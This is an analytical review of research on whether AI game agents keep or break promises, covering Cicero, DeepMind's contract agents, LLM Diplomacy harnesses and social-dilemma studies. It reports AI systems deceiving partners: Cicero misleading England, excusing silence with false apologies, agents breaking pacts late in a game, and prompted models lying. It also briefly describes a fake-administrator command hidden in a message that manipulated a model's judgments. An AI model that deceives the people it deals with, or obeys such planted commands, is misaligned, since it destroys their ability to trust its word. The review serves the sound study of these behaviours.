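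To train Cicero's language model to write messages that matched a plan, Meta needed to know the plans behind millions of old human messages. It couldn't rely on the orders players later gave, because some players had lied. It therefore trained another model to infer which orders a message implied, and left the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive out of that model's training data. A turn looked deceptive if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was likely to follow. Ideally, if a player wrote that he was moving to Holland and then went elsewhere, this second model would still label the message with a move to Holland. The language model would then learn to write such a message when Cicero's plan was to move there.

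Giving the model intents worked fairly well. Expert players judged 93% of its unfiltered messages for 126 positions consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that didn't receive intents. The filter for the remaining contradictions caught 65% of them in a test, but that figure is rough because the test contained only 20 contradictions among 1,013 messages.

### How an honest message became a broken promise

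All of these measures tie a message to Cicero's plan at the time of writing, but the plan could change afterwards. Cicero might tell England early in a turn that it would stay out of the North Sea, then change its plan after a better offer from Germany later that turn. It would submit the new orders, and nothing in its design made it tell England.

In the next turn, Cicero planned afresh. An old promise could still change what it expected others to do, but it affected the choice of its own orders through only one small term. Cicero picked the orders with the highest value of

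expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability that a person would give these orders, given the conversation)

Suppose Cicero has promised not to attack England, and the model of human play assigns keeping the promise 100 times the probability of attacking. This adds 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, to the value of keeping the promise relative to attacking. An attack would outweigh the promise if it raised Cicero's expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points, which is about a tenth of the 14.3% that the average player scores in a seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the term as a preference for consistency with the dialogue when several options have similar values.

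Age itself probably reduced the penalty for breaking an agreement, although nobody designed Cicero to work that way. Its models could read at most 2,048 tokens, and the board and recent orders took up part of that. Cicero sent and received 292 messages in an average game, which would leave about seven tokens per message even if the text contained only messages. By the last years of a game, a pact from 1901 had very likely dropped out of the text unless somebody had mentioned it again, and Cicero then faced no penalty for breaking it.

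Cicero also had little incentive to protect its reputation. The model that estimated its expected score took the board and the recent moves as input, but none of the dialogue. It gave the same estimate whether or not an attack broke a promise, so it couldn't account for the distrust that followed a broken one.

Cicero's promises about later turns were the least connected to its plans. To save time, Meta limited the planner to orders for the current turn, and a model that imitated people filled in the rest of the intent. If Cicero offered in spring to support Germany in the fall, the offer reflected what a person in its position might do, and the planner had not examined that later move. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game.

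It is hard to say whether such a program breaks agreements deliberately. The planner kept no list of promises, so it could hardly break one on purpose, but its input included the text of recent promises, which had some effect on its plans.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, and Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, said publicly that it would never intentionally backstab. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) went through the published game transcripts and, in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar".

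Park and colleagues' main case comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany, so it can't simply have changed its plans later.

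Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of betrayal in two other cases. In one, Cicero again played France and agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, but soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In the other, it played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with the human player of Russia by attacking. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria. Park and colleagues don't say how old the agreement with Russia was. The other two promises seem to have been recent, so none of the three cases shows how Cicero treated a promise known to be old.

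Cicero's answer to Russia is also poor evidence of why it attacked. The planner chose its orders, while the explanation came from a language model trained on text that included thousands of human excuses. The same model once explained a ten-minute server outage by writing that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The charge of premeditation is harder to assess. Park and colleagues define deception by its effects, as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, and the messages to England fit that definition. But premeditation suggests a plan to deceive, and Cicero's plans contained only orders for armies and fleets, not aims such as making England feel safe. In the league, Meta also ran each conversation on a separate machine, so messages to England and to Germany could be based on slightly different versions of the plan.

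Other parts of the design support the charge of deception. The language model could read the conversation with Germany while it wrote to England, and it had learned from human players, who set such traps. One filter estimated how well Cicero's planned orders would do after the recipient had read each of eight candidate messages. When the estimates differed enough, it removed the three messages with the lowest estimates. If Cicero planned to attack England, the filter favoured messages that left England exposed. Cicero could therefore mislead its victims systematically even though no part of it represented the deception as a goal.

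The closest thing to a reply comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero and whose recollections appear in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He says that Cicero generally did not lie about what it was doing, because players who often lie lose the others' trust. When it was about to betray a player, it usually stopped writing to them. The language model produced candidate messages that were honest about the attack, and the filter rejected them all because sending them would have been bad strategy.

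In the next turn, Cicero would often apologise to a player it was still trying to work with, writing that it hadn't seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who say the same kind of thing after a silence. The apology worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. If his account is right, Cicero was honest about its plans mainly when honesty would do little harm to its position, and the apology itself was false. An ally who relied on an earlier promise also got no warning, so Cicero's silence can't count as renegotiation.

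Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for the version of the game without messages. Diplodocus, playing Italy, first moved into one of his home centres in Austria. It then seemed to signal friendship by building fleets and repeatedly supporting his units when they didn't need it. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. This wasn't a broken agreement, because the program had promised nothing in words, but it shows that a program can exploit trust without language. These accounts are one expert's memories, and he co-authored the original Cicero paper.

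### How often Cicero and people broke their word

Selected cases can't show how common broken promises were. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to count them in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero playing the remaining powers. Turns lasted ten minutes, and games typically ended after 14 turns. The human players knew they would face a program, unlike those in Meta's league. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie.

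Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its skill at negotiation probably contributed little. In another 180 games among copies of Cicero, the researchers varied how well some of the copies could communicate. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

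To find broken commitments, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that translated messages into moves and compared these with the sender's orders at the end of the same turn. They checked the program's results against experts' judgments on 4,792 messages. It found 20 of the 28 broken commitments that the experts had identified and raised 19 false alarms. Because broken commitments were so rare, these false alarms made up about half of its findings.

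The formula for a judge's errors from Lee and colleagues can correct the published rates:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On these estimates, people broke commitments to one another about three times as often as Cicero broke commitments to people. The correction assumes that the detector makes the same errors on messages from people and from Cicero, which may not be true if people write more vaguely. The percentages are also shares of all messages, including small talk, so a player who never promised anything would score zero. Calculating how often players kept their promises would require knowing how many of the messages contained one.

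They also don't cover old promises, because the detector compared each message only with orders from the same turn and looked back no further than the previous message. It checked only moves, so it missed promises about relationships. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed to work with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, against Austria and then deceived it. The detector had nothing to compare that agreement with.

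The players' own labels show that people, too, send honest messages and break their word later. In one game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. The person playing France agreed, marked the answer as truthful and then moved into Burgundy. The experts considered 16 of 1,611 sampled messages from human players to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. The senders had also marked as lies 72 messages that the experts didn't recognise as such, many of them perhaps about alliances rather than moves.

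The labelling method comes from Peskov and colleagues, who published some 17,000 annotated Diplomacy messages in *It takes two to lie* (2020). Niculae and colleagues had earlier looked for signs of a coming betrayal in players' language, in *Linguistic harbingers of betrayal* (2015). In the games with Cicero, people told one another 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients recognised five. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments.

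People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are shares of all the messages people sent. Lies made up about 5% of people's messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that players believed Cicero didn't hold grudges. If so, the players acted as theory predicts towards a victim that doesn't retaliate.

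Meta AI (2022) announced that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. In a survey of players in the later games, which drew 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the programs, while 31% disagreed when asked about other players in general. The players knew they were facing a program, which may explain much of the difference.

### Contracts, deviators and sanctions

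Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied agreements made without language. They started with agents that already played Diplomacy without messages. Each agent had a policy, which gives the probability of every possible set of orders, and a value function, which estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers kept both fixed and added a way for the agents to make contracts.

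A contract restricts what two players may do in the next turn. In one version, the only contract available was peace, under which neither player could move into a province the other occupied, enter or hold a supply centre the other owned, or help anybody else to do so. In the other, a contract fixed every order both players would give, and each player could choose only one contract per turn. The agents simulated the next turn many times with and without a contract, and looked for contracts that improved both players' prospects in a balanced way.

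With binding peace contracts, agents that could negotiate won up to 56% more often than agents that couldn't. With binding contracts that fixed every order, they won up to 2.5 times as often.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The Simple Deviator signed a contract and then moved as if the contract didn't exist. The Conditional Deviator assumed that its partner would comply and looked for the best way to exploit that. In this report's terms, the first breach is a lapse and the second is a betrayal. Compared with honest agents that never retaliated, the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often, and the Simple Deviator also won significantly more often.

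The researchers tested two defences, and in both the victim reacted for the rest of the game. One kind of agent refused all further contracts with a player that had broken one. The other, the Sanctioning Agent, went on the attack by choosing the orders with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × the offender's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one set of orders gives the victim a 20% chance of winning and the offender 30%, and another gives them 18% and 10%. An ordinary agent picks the first. A Sanctioning Agent compares −10 with +8 and picks the second, so it gives up two points of its own chance to take away 20 of the offender's.

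Refusing contracts greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Both defences depended only on the orders, so a forgotten contract led to the same punishment as a deliberate breach.

A smarter deviator would wait for the right moment. The Learned Deviator kept its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the others' ability to retaliate was below another. The researchers tuned both thresholds to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents, with these results:

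| | Peace contracts | Contracts that fix every order |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins, compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a deviation that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

If every game has one winner, an advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. The researchers ran a little over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds and reported the best pair, so a gap this small could be mostly chance. The agent also waited until it was already in a strong position before breaking contracts, so the wins in the last row may not be due to breaking them.

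Every promise in these experiments was one turn old when the agents kept or broke it, even in turn 82. By then, a partner might have seen an agent keep dozens of contracts, but that record was a poor predictor of what the agent would do in the one turn that mattered. An agent that signs five contracts per turn for 100 turns and breaks one has honoured 99.8% of them, and that breach may have decided the game. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

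Sanctions made honesty advantageous here, but the conditions were favourable. The victim knew exactly what the contract required, saw every order and never forgot a breach. It was also willing to hurt its own chances to punish one, and most of the other players would have done the same if wronged. These conditions may not hold when players negotiate in ordinary language. A player may have promised only to "work together", and a language model that summarises earlier turns may leave out both the promise and the betrayal.

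Even with formal contracts, Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, so an agent could still gain slightly by changing its behaviour. Punishing puts an agent at a disadvantage once many players break contracts, so agents that keep learning may stop punishing and may also start to break contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that having the same agents meet over several games, or giving them a system for tracking reputations, might prevent this gradual loss of cooperation.

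## Language models in Diplomacy and conquest games

General-purpose language models can play Diplomacy without a separate planner like Cicero's. The same model negotiates, takes notes and writes the orders, so a promise can influence a move whenever it appears in the text the model reads. Two studies have counted how often such models keep their word in conquest games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tested four models from 2025 but checked each promise only against the orders for the turn in which the model made it. O'Neill and colleagues compared people with six models from 2025 and early 2026 over whole games but didn't separate old promises from new ones.

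### How the Diplomacy test worked

Duffy and colleagues built a harness, a program that describes the board to a language model in words and passes its messages and orders back to the game. The models exchange messages in three rounds per turn. Each model then writes a diary entry recording what it has agreed to and whether it intends to follow through, and labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. The model is told that it won't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders. At that point it has the latest messages, its recent diary entries, its labels and a list of past orders.

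A pact a model made in 1902 can therefore affect its orders in 1908 only through its own notes or a label such as "ally". The labels are a weak form of memory because, in almost every model, they became more hostile as the model gained supply centres, which is also when breaking a pact starts to be advantageous.

Other players can also persuade a model to change its labels. In one experiment, every power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one turn of negotiation to change that. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command hidden in a message worked about as often as the most successful of these tactics and shifted the labels more than twice as far. Copies of Mistral-Small, a small open model, played all the powers Turkey targeted, so stronger models may be harder to persuade.

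To measure reliability, the researchers followed one model at a time as France, in eight games per model, mainly against small open models. The first of the two gpt-4o judges sorted France's promises into four types, and the second decided from the next set of orders whether France had kept its word. It marked these shares as broken:

| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
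|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence (not attacking, or protecting) | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Offence (attacking together) | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support (adding strength to another's unit) | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

The overall rate of broken promises, averaged over games, ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates, but the figures also include promises that a model forgot or failed to carry out.

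These rates don't measure whether the models keep old promises, because the judge checked every promise in the table less than one turn after it was made. If France promised to leave Italy alone for the rest of the game and attacked two turns later, the promise counted as kept. The judge could also mark France's offer to support Germany next year as broken before the support was due.

### Strategy or mistakes?

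All four models broke most of their promises to attack or give support, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral or not attack. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of making promises that are easy to keep and breaking the ones that would limit the models' freedom most. They also found that the models broke promises more often to immediate neighbours, who tend to be allies early in the game and rivals later.

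Mistakes and passivity would produce much the same table. A model that promises support has to write a valid support order. The harness lists each unit's legal moves and the ways a player's own units can support one another, but the model has to work out how to support another power. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of all orders. The researchers note that models rarely tried support orders and often got them wrong, and that about half of the top models' valid support orders failed. Some of these failed because an enemy interfered.

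Many models also ordered more than half of their units to hold, or stay where they are. Mistral-Small did so in 58.9% of its orders before the researchers rewrote its instructions. If France told all its units to hold, it would break 0% of its promises of neutrality and 100% of its promises to join an attack, without any strategy. Mistral-Small also had the highest rates of broken promises for offence and support, which is consistent with this explanation.

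The definition of a promise adds to the problem because the first judge is instructed to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. If France suggests a joint attack on Germany and England refuses, France has promised nothing, but the judge may still record a promise, and then a breach when France does not attack.

Kimi-K2 had the highest overall rate of broken promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash the lowest, and comparing them helps to separate disregard for agreements from incompetence. The two models broke nearly the same share of their promises to attack, and their rates for support were only six points apart. On neutrality and defence, Kimi-K2's rates were more than two and a half times as high. A shared weakness in writing orders could explain the similar rates but not the gap on neutrality, because a model has to do something hostile to break a promise of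 neutrality. Invalid orders alone are also too rare to account for breach rates of 60% to 78%. The most plausible reading is that some of the broken promises of neutrality reflect a real disregard for agreements, while the figures for attack and support reflect both disregard and incompetence in unknown proportions.

Kimi-K2's overall rate is also higher because nearly half of its promises concerned joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini-2.5-Flash's. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, since Kimi-K2's rate would still have been about 48% instead of 51% with Gemini-2.5-Flash's mix of promises.

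The judges were only moderately consistent. When the researchers ran gpt-4o three times on 50 messages, with different amounts of randomness, the runs agreed on 84% of them. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.5 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Because all three judges were the same model, the check would miss any error that gpt-4o makes every time. Without human labels, nobody can apply the correction for judge errors. False alarms would distort the lowest rates most. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of kept promises, almost all of Gemini-2.5-Flash's 10.4% for neutrality would be false alarms.

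The harness already makes each model state in its diary whether it intends to keep its agreements, so a better test can compare the diary with the model's orders. A model that writes that it will support Germany and then submits an invalid order has made a mistake, whereas one that promised support but writes that it will withhold it has betrayed Germany. Duffy and colleagues released data from their games with *Democratizing Diplomacy*, so others may be able to make this comparison.

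### Two deals that went wrong

In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, broke an agreement too late for the automatic check to detect it. In fall 1906, France gave Italy an ultimatum to pull its armies back to Trieste and Rome. In return, France would move an army from Piedmont to Tuscany, discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps and leave Italy secure. Italy complied in full. In spring 1908, three turns after the deal, France invaded Italy with the army in Tuscany.

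Duffy and colleagues describe this as calculated aggression. In the diary entry they quote, Kimi-K2 does plan the move, noting that the army threatens Italy, that taking Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings, and that a fleet can support the attack. But Kimi-K2 doesn't mention the 1906 deal there, so the entry doesn't show whether it decided to break its word or no longer took the deal into account. The deal also had no end date, and Kimi-K2 might have argued that it had expired.

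Kimi-K2 lost out in another deal when it played Turkey and o3, an OpenAI model, played Russia. In fall 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed even though it could have defended itself. The next turn, o3 took Constantinople and also moved to capture Ankara. Two years later, o3 asked Kimi-K2 to disband its last fleet and promised not to pester it in any future games, and Kimi-K2 accepted. A model's diary doesn't carry over between games in this harness, so that promise could hardly be tested.

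Weak evidence suggests that o3's agreements held it back in other games. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages, but by only 0.65 points in games with messages, a lead that could easily be chance. The researchers had suspected that good relationships make a model reluctant to take territory from its allies. The smaller lead fits that idea, but it could also mean that Kimi-K2 gained more from talking, for example by issuing ultimatums. The researchers didn't report a test of whether the two leads differ.

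### People and models under the same rules

O'Neill and colleagues designed their game to be easier to play than Diplomacy, so that the results would depend more on negotiation. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has the secret objective of controlling two particular regions in opposite corners of the map. Players see only their own territories and those next to them. On its turn, a player can open one private negotiation of up to eight messages and can "support" another player by placing up to two armies on that player's territory. Players can't keep these armies for themselves. The instructions remind the models that deals are non-binding and may change over time, so the models have some licence to break them.

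Forty people played 82 games, each against three models. Models alone then played from the same starting positions. In one set of these games, the players, called the reference agents, came from all six models. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the human player's place.

O'Neill and colleagues count promises more strictly than the Diplomacy study does. GPT-5.2 read each negotiation and entered the terms in a form that accepted only explicit commitments of support, so "I have your back" didn't count as a promise to send armies. A program then compared the form with the player's later actions, so no language model had to decide whether a promise had been kept. The researchers say only that the program used actions taken after the agreement, so it's unclear how long it kept checking pacts with no stated duration.

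People kept 65.4% of their promises, the reference agents 70.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.7%. The abstract describes people as "significantly less reliable partners" than the models, but only the difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant. If people and the reference agents were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 43% of the time.

Even the gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not mean that Gemini is more loyal. People offered support in about one deal in 16, while Gemini promised it about once for every two deals. Sending support takes a single command and uses armies that would otherwise be idle, so players who promise it often may find it easier to score well. The people also faced only AI opponents. In the games with Cicero, people lied more to the program than to each other, so they might have kept more promises to human partners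 here as well.

The support promises could also help settle the question about Diplomacy. If models usually keep them in this game, where support is easy to give, their failures in Diplomacy are probably due more to the difficulty of the orders than to strategy. O'Neill and colleagues should be able to check this, because their form records the type of each commitment.

A player can deceive others often and still keep most of its promises. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare what models said in negotiations with their private reasoning. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partner in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the reference agents, although it kept more of its promises than they did. It could do both by sending the armies it had promised while hiding its objective. A player's record of kept promises is therefore incomplete evidence of whether it will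 keep a pact.

### Prompts that change how often models keep their word

O'Neill and colleagues next gave one of the reference agents an extra instruction and ran 162 starting positions with each version:

| Extra instruction | Negotiations with deception | Follow-through rate | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 70.6% | 22.2% |
| Choose one partner and negotiate with it every turn | 7.4% | 77.0% | 16.7% |
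| Ask for more support | 22.9% | 69.6% | 30.9% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.3% | 63.9% | 30.9% |
| Use deception when necessary | 83.0% | 62.2% | 32.7% |

Instructing agents to deceive raised deception in what they said by 62 percentage points but lowered the rate at which they kept promises by only about eight. Most of the additional deception must therefore have taken forms other than breaking recorded promises. The agent won 53 games with the instruction, compared with 36 without it.

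Agents with a single partner kept more of their promises, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to repeated interaction. The instruction may also have raised the rate more directly, since it told the agent to return to the same partner regardless of circumstances. An agent with one partner is also less likely to make conflicting promises to different players. And two players who negotiate every turn keep renewing their agreements, so the higher rate may be partly due to their promises being more recent on average, but the published figures can't show this.

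The table does not show that keeping promises loses games. The drop in wins with a single partner could be chance (p = 0.10), and asking for more support raised the win rate with almost no change in follow-through. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% of its promises and won 44.6% of its games, twice the share that the reference agents won from the same positions. The gain from the deception prompt is less likely to be chance (p = 0.017), but the researchers compared the win rates of five modified agents with the baseline, and a strict correction for five comparisons would require p < 0.01.

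The deceptive agent also had favourable conditions. Only one player per game received the instruction, and its opponents couldn't know its record from earlier games. An agent that met the same opponents again might lose more from a bad reputation than it gained from deception.

### From turn 3 to turn 17

O'Neill and colleagues also trace the alliance between Yellow and Blue. In turn 6, Yellow persuaded Blue to attack Green, although Yellow was allied with Green as well. After Blue turned on Yellow too, Yellow restored their alliance to exploit Blue's support. The alliance ended in turn 17 with Yellow's winning attack.

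This case shows that a model can use an alliance over many turns for its own ends, but it isn't evidence that Yellow's commitment weakened with time. Yellow concealed from the beginning that the allies' objectives conflicted, so it may never have meant to keep the alliance for the whole game. A list of breaches would look the same if Yellow had made a sincere promise and later abandoned it, but one could distinguish the two cases by reading Yellow's private reasoning from turn 3.

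The game was also unusually long. The history that the agents read lists different players' moves under the same turn number, so turn 17 is probably the seventeenth round, while the average game lasts eight. A pact made in round 3 of an average game can be at most five rounds old when the game ends. A study of ten-round-old promises would have to rely on the longest games, which may differ from the rest because nobody won early.

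O'Neill and colleagues plan to release the data from the games between models. Other researchers could then calculate how often models break pacts at each age, though they might find few old pacts.

### Announcements in a nuclear crisis

Some studies use longer games, but they test whether a model does what it announced in the same turn, which is narrower than whether it keeps a promise. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games, some lasting 40 turns. Each turn, both models announced a step on a 30-step scale from surrender to nuclear war, then privately chose their real step. The announced and real steps matched in 75.3% of turns for GPT-5.2, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

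These announcements concern the same turn, and the rival sees them only after both sides have acted. The rival therefore can't rely on them as Blue relies on a pact, but it can use them afterwards to judge whether the other side means what it says.

Payne argues that Claude Sonnet 4 built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. Its actions matched its announcements in 84% of turns at the low end of the escalation scale, but went beyond them in 70% of turns in the middle and 60% at the top. The measure exaggerates this contrast. Payne gives each step on the scale a number and counts a match if the announced and actual steps are less than about 50 points apart, so a model that announces artillery exchanges (60) and launches all-out conventional war (100) has matched its announcement. Higher up, neighbouring steps are often 75 or more points apart, so a one-step difference is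 often a mismatch. Payne also sorts the turns by the action taken, and the most extreme actions are the most likely to exceed what a model announced. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did less than it had announced in the middle and at the top of the scale, so the tendency to overshoot is probably real.

Simulated accidents also complicate the comparison of words and actions, because they sometimes push a nuclear action to a higher step than the model chose. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often announced more than it did. In turn 19 it announced a nuclear campaign and chose exactly that step, but an accident turned it into full nuclear war. Payne lists the turn as an announcement of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, although GPT-5.2 had been honest about its choice. Its rival, Gemini 3 Flash, had predicted a conventional attack based on the earlier gaps between GPT-5.2's words and actions.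 Gemini was wrong to rely on that record in the turn that decided the game, much as the partners of DeepMind's Learned Deviator would be wrong to rely on its long run of honoured contracts.

The conditional threats in these games are closer to promises, because they can be tested in later turns. Payne counted 285 statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that", of which GPT-5.2 made 241. The rival de-escalated in the turn after only 27% of them. This figure measures whether the threats worked. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with matching action, but doesn't report how often a model carried out a threat after the rival did what the model had warned against. That rate, broken down by how many turns had passed since the threat, would be useful here.

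Payne's design also gives a rival's old breaches more weight than its old kept promises. Each model sees a panel with its rival's announcements and actions from the last five turns, so older turns in which the rival kept its word drop out. A major nuclear escalation beyond what the rival announced stays on a separate list, where its stated strength fades by about 15% per turn and is still around 20% after ten turns. Any lasting distrust the models show after such a breach therefore comes partly from the design.

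### Training without a reward for loyalty

Models may also learn during training how to treat agreements. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined Qwen3-235B while it learned Diplomacy by trial and error in ten-phase games. The model earned one point for each supply centre it gained and lost one for each it lost, with a small bonus for holding more centres than at the start. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, but nothing for keeping a promise. This kind of reward encourages a model to talk and to expand, and keeping agreements increases the reward only if it leads to more territory within the ten phases.

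The study doesn't establish that such training makes the model more treacherous. Yan and colleagues used automated tools to generate hypotheses about how the model had changed. One concerned proposing pacts while secretly planning aggression against the same powers. They then asked an LLM judge to tell early samples of play from late ones, with and without this hypothesis as a hint. The hint raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, but the result was far from significant (p = 0.65). A hypothesis about words such as "alliance" and "cooperation" came closer to significance (p = 0.07).

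The test was also poorly suited to the question because each sample contained only 250 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a full game. A sample might show a pact and a private plan to break it, but would rarely show both a pact and its breach several turns later. To find out whether training changes how a model treats old agreements, researchers would have to follow individual pacts through complete games from early and late in training.

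### When nobody signs

Some games produce hardly any agreements to study. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) ran 54 two-player matches among 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each side tries to destroy the other's base, but players can send a free message every turn and propose a ceasefire or peace. The models did both often but almost never reached a deal, and only one match ended in peace.

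The scoring explains much of this. A win earns three points and peace earns each side one, so a player does better by making peace only if their chance of winning is below one third. In an even match, fighting earns about 1.5 points on average, or somewhat less if both sides might destroy each other. The two players have little to offer each other, as game theory predicts when only two opponents remain.

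A ceasefire in Ricci's game lasts three turns, so even an accepted one would have tested only recent promises. The design is still suited to studying older ones. The models start afresh every turn and don't see the details of earlier battles, but they receive up to 40 of the latest messages, proposals and replies. In a similar game with three or more players and pacts that last ten turns, the model would see the terms of an old agreement when it decides whether to attack.

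## Repeated social dilemmas in which agents announce their moves

Players in Diplomacy and Risk make many vague promises, and an order can fail even when a player meant to keep its word. Simpler games avoid both problems. Each agent announces a move, such as ordering the cheap dish in a restaurant, then makes a move, and a program compares the two. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. However, agents keep or break their announcements almost immediately, and always within one round in the two main studies, both from 2026. These studies show how honest models are about their next move and how that honesty changes during a game, but they give only indirect evidence about whether models keep old promises.

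### One announcement and one move

In April 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games that last a single round. Three of the games offer two options:

- In the restaurant game, players split the bill equally and order a cheap or an expensive dish.
- In the volunteering game, somebody must give up a small gain or everybody who held back suffers a large loss.
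- In the bar game, going out is fun only if fewer than half of the players go.

In the other three games, players pick a number from 0 to 5. The number is how many fish they take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many, how many tokens they contribute to a shared pool, or how much effort they put into a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

The researchers told each model what it had supposedly announced, rather than letting it write its own announcement. They also told it what the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. They tested every distinct combination of announcements in groups of three to five. On average, the models departed from their assigned announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

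An agent that ignored its own announcement would depart from it in half of the scenarios with two options and five sixths of those with six options, or two thirds on average over the six games. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size, as expected if the announcement had no influence on it. The lower average of 56.6% suggests that announcements made most models slightly less likely to choose a different move. The effect was much larger for Qwen3-30B, which never departed from its announcement in the token game.

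Some of the assigned announcements were also foolish to keep. In one scenario, three players share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. The model has announced two fish and the others four each, so everyone gets nothing if all three keep their word. If the model takes one fish instead, the lake survives and the model earns 1. Shi and colleagues count this as a lie, but one that hurts nobody. They sort deviations into four types by who gains, assuming that the other players do as they announced:

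| Type of deviation | Does the agent gain? | Effect on the group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Yes | No harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Yes | Harm | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No | Benefit | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No | No benefit | 19.3% |

Models took profitable opportunities to deviate about twice as often when deviating didn't harm the group. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games. Every profitable deviation harms the group in the restaurant and token games, and none does in the volunteering and bar games. The gap could come from models avoiding harm to the group, but it may instead reflect other differences between the games, such as how easy it is to work out the best move.

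### Plan, announcement, move

In July 2026, largely the same team let the models choose their own announcements and play the six games for ten rounds. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used groups of five agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick, and ran each combination of game and group 20 times. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan, stating the move it intended to make, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
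2. The agents made their announcements in a fixed order, and each could read the earlier ones.
3. Each agent read all the announcements, along with its own plan, and privately chose its move.
4. Each agent saw everybody's moves and payoffs, then gave every other player a trust score from 1 to 5 with a sentence or two of explanation.

Only the trust scores and explanations carried over to the next round.

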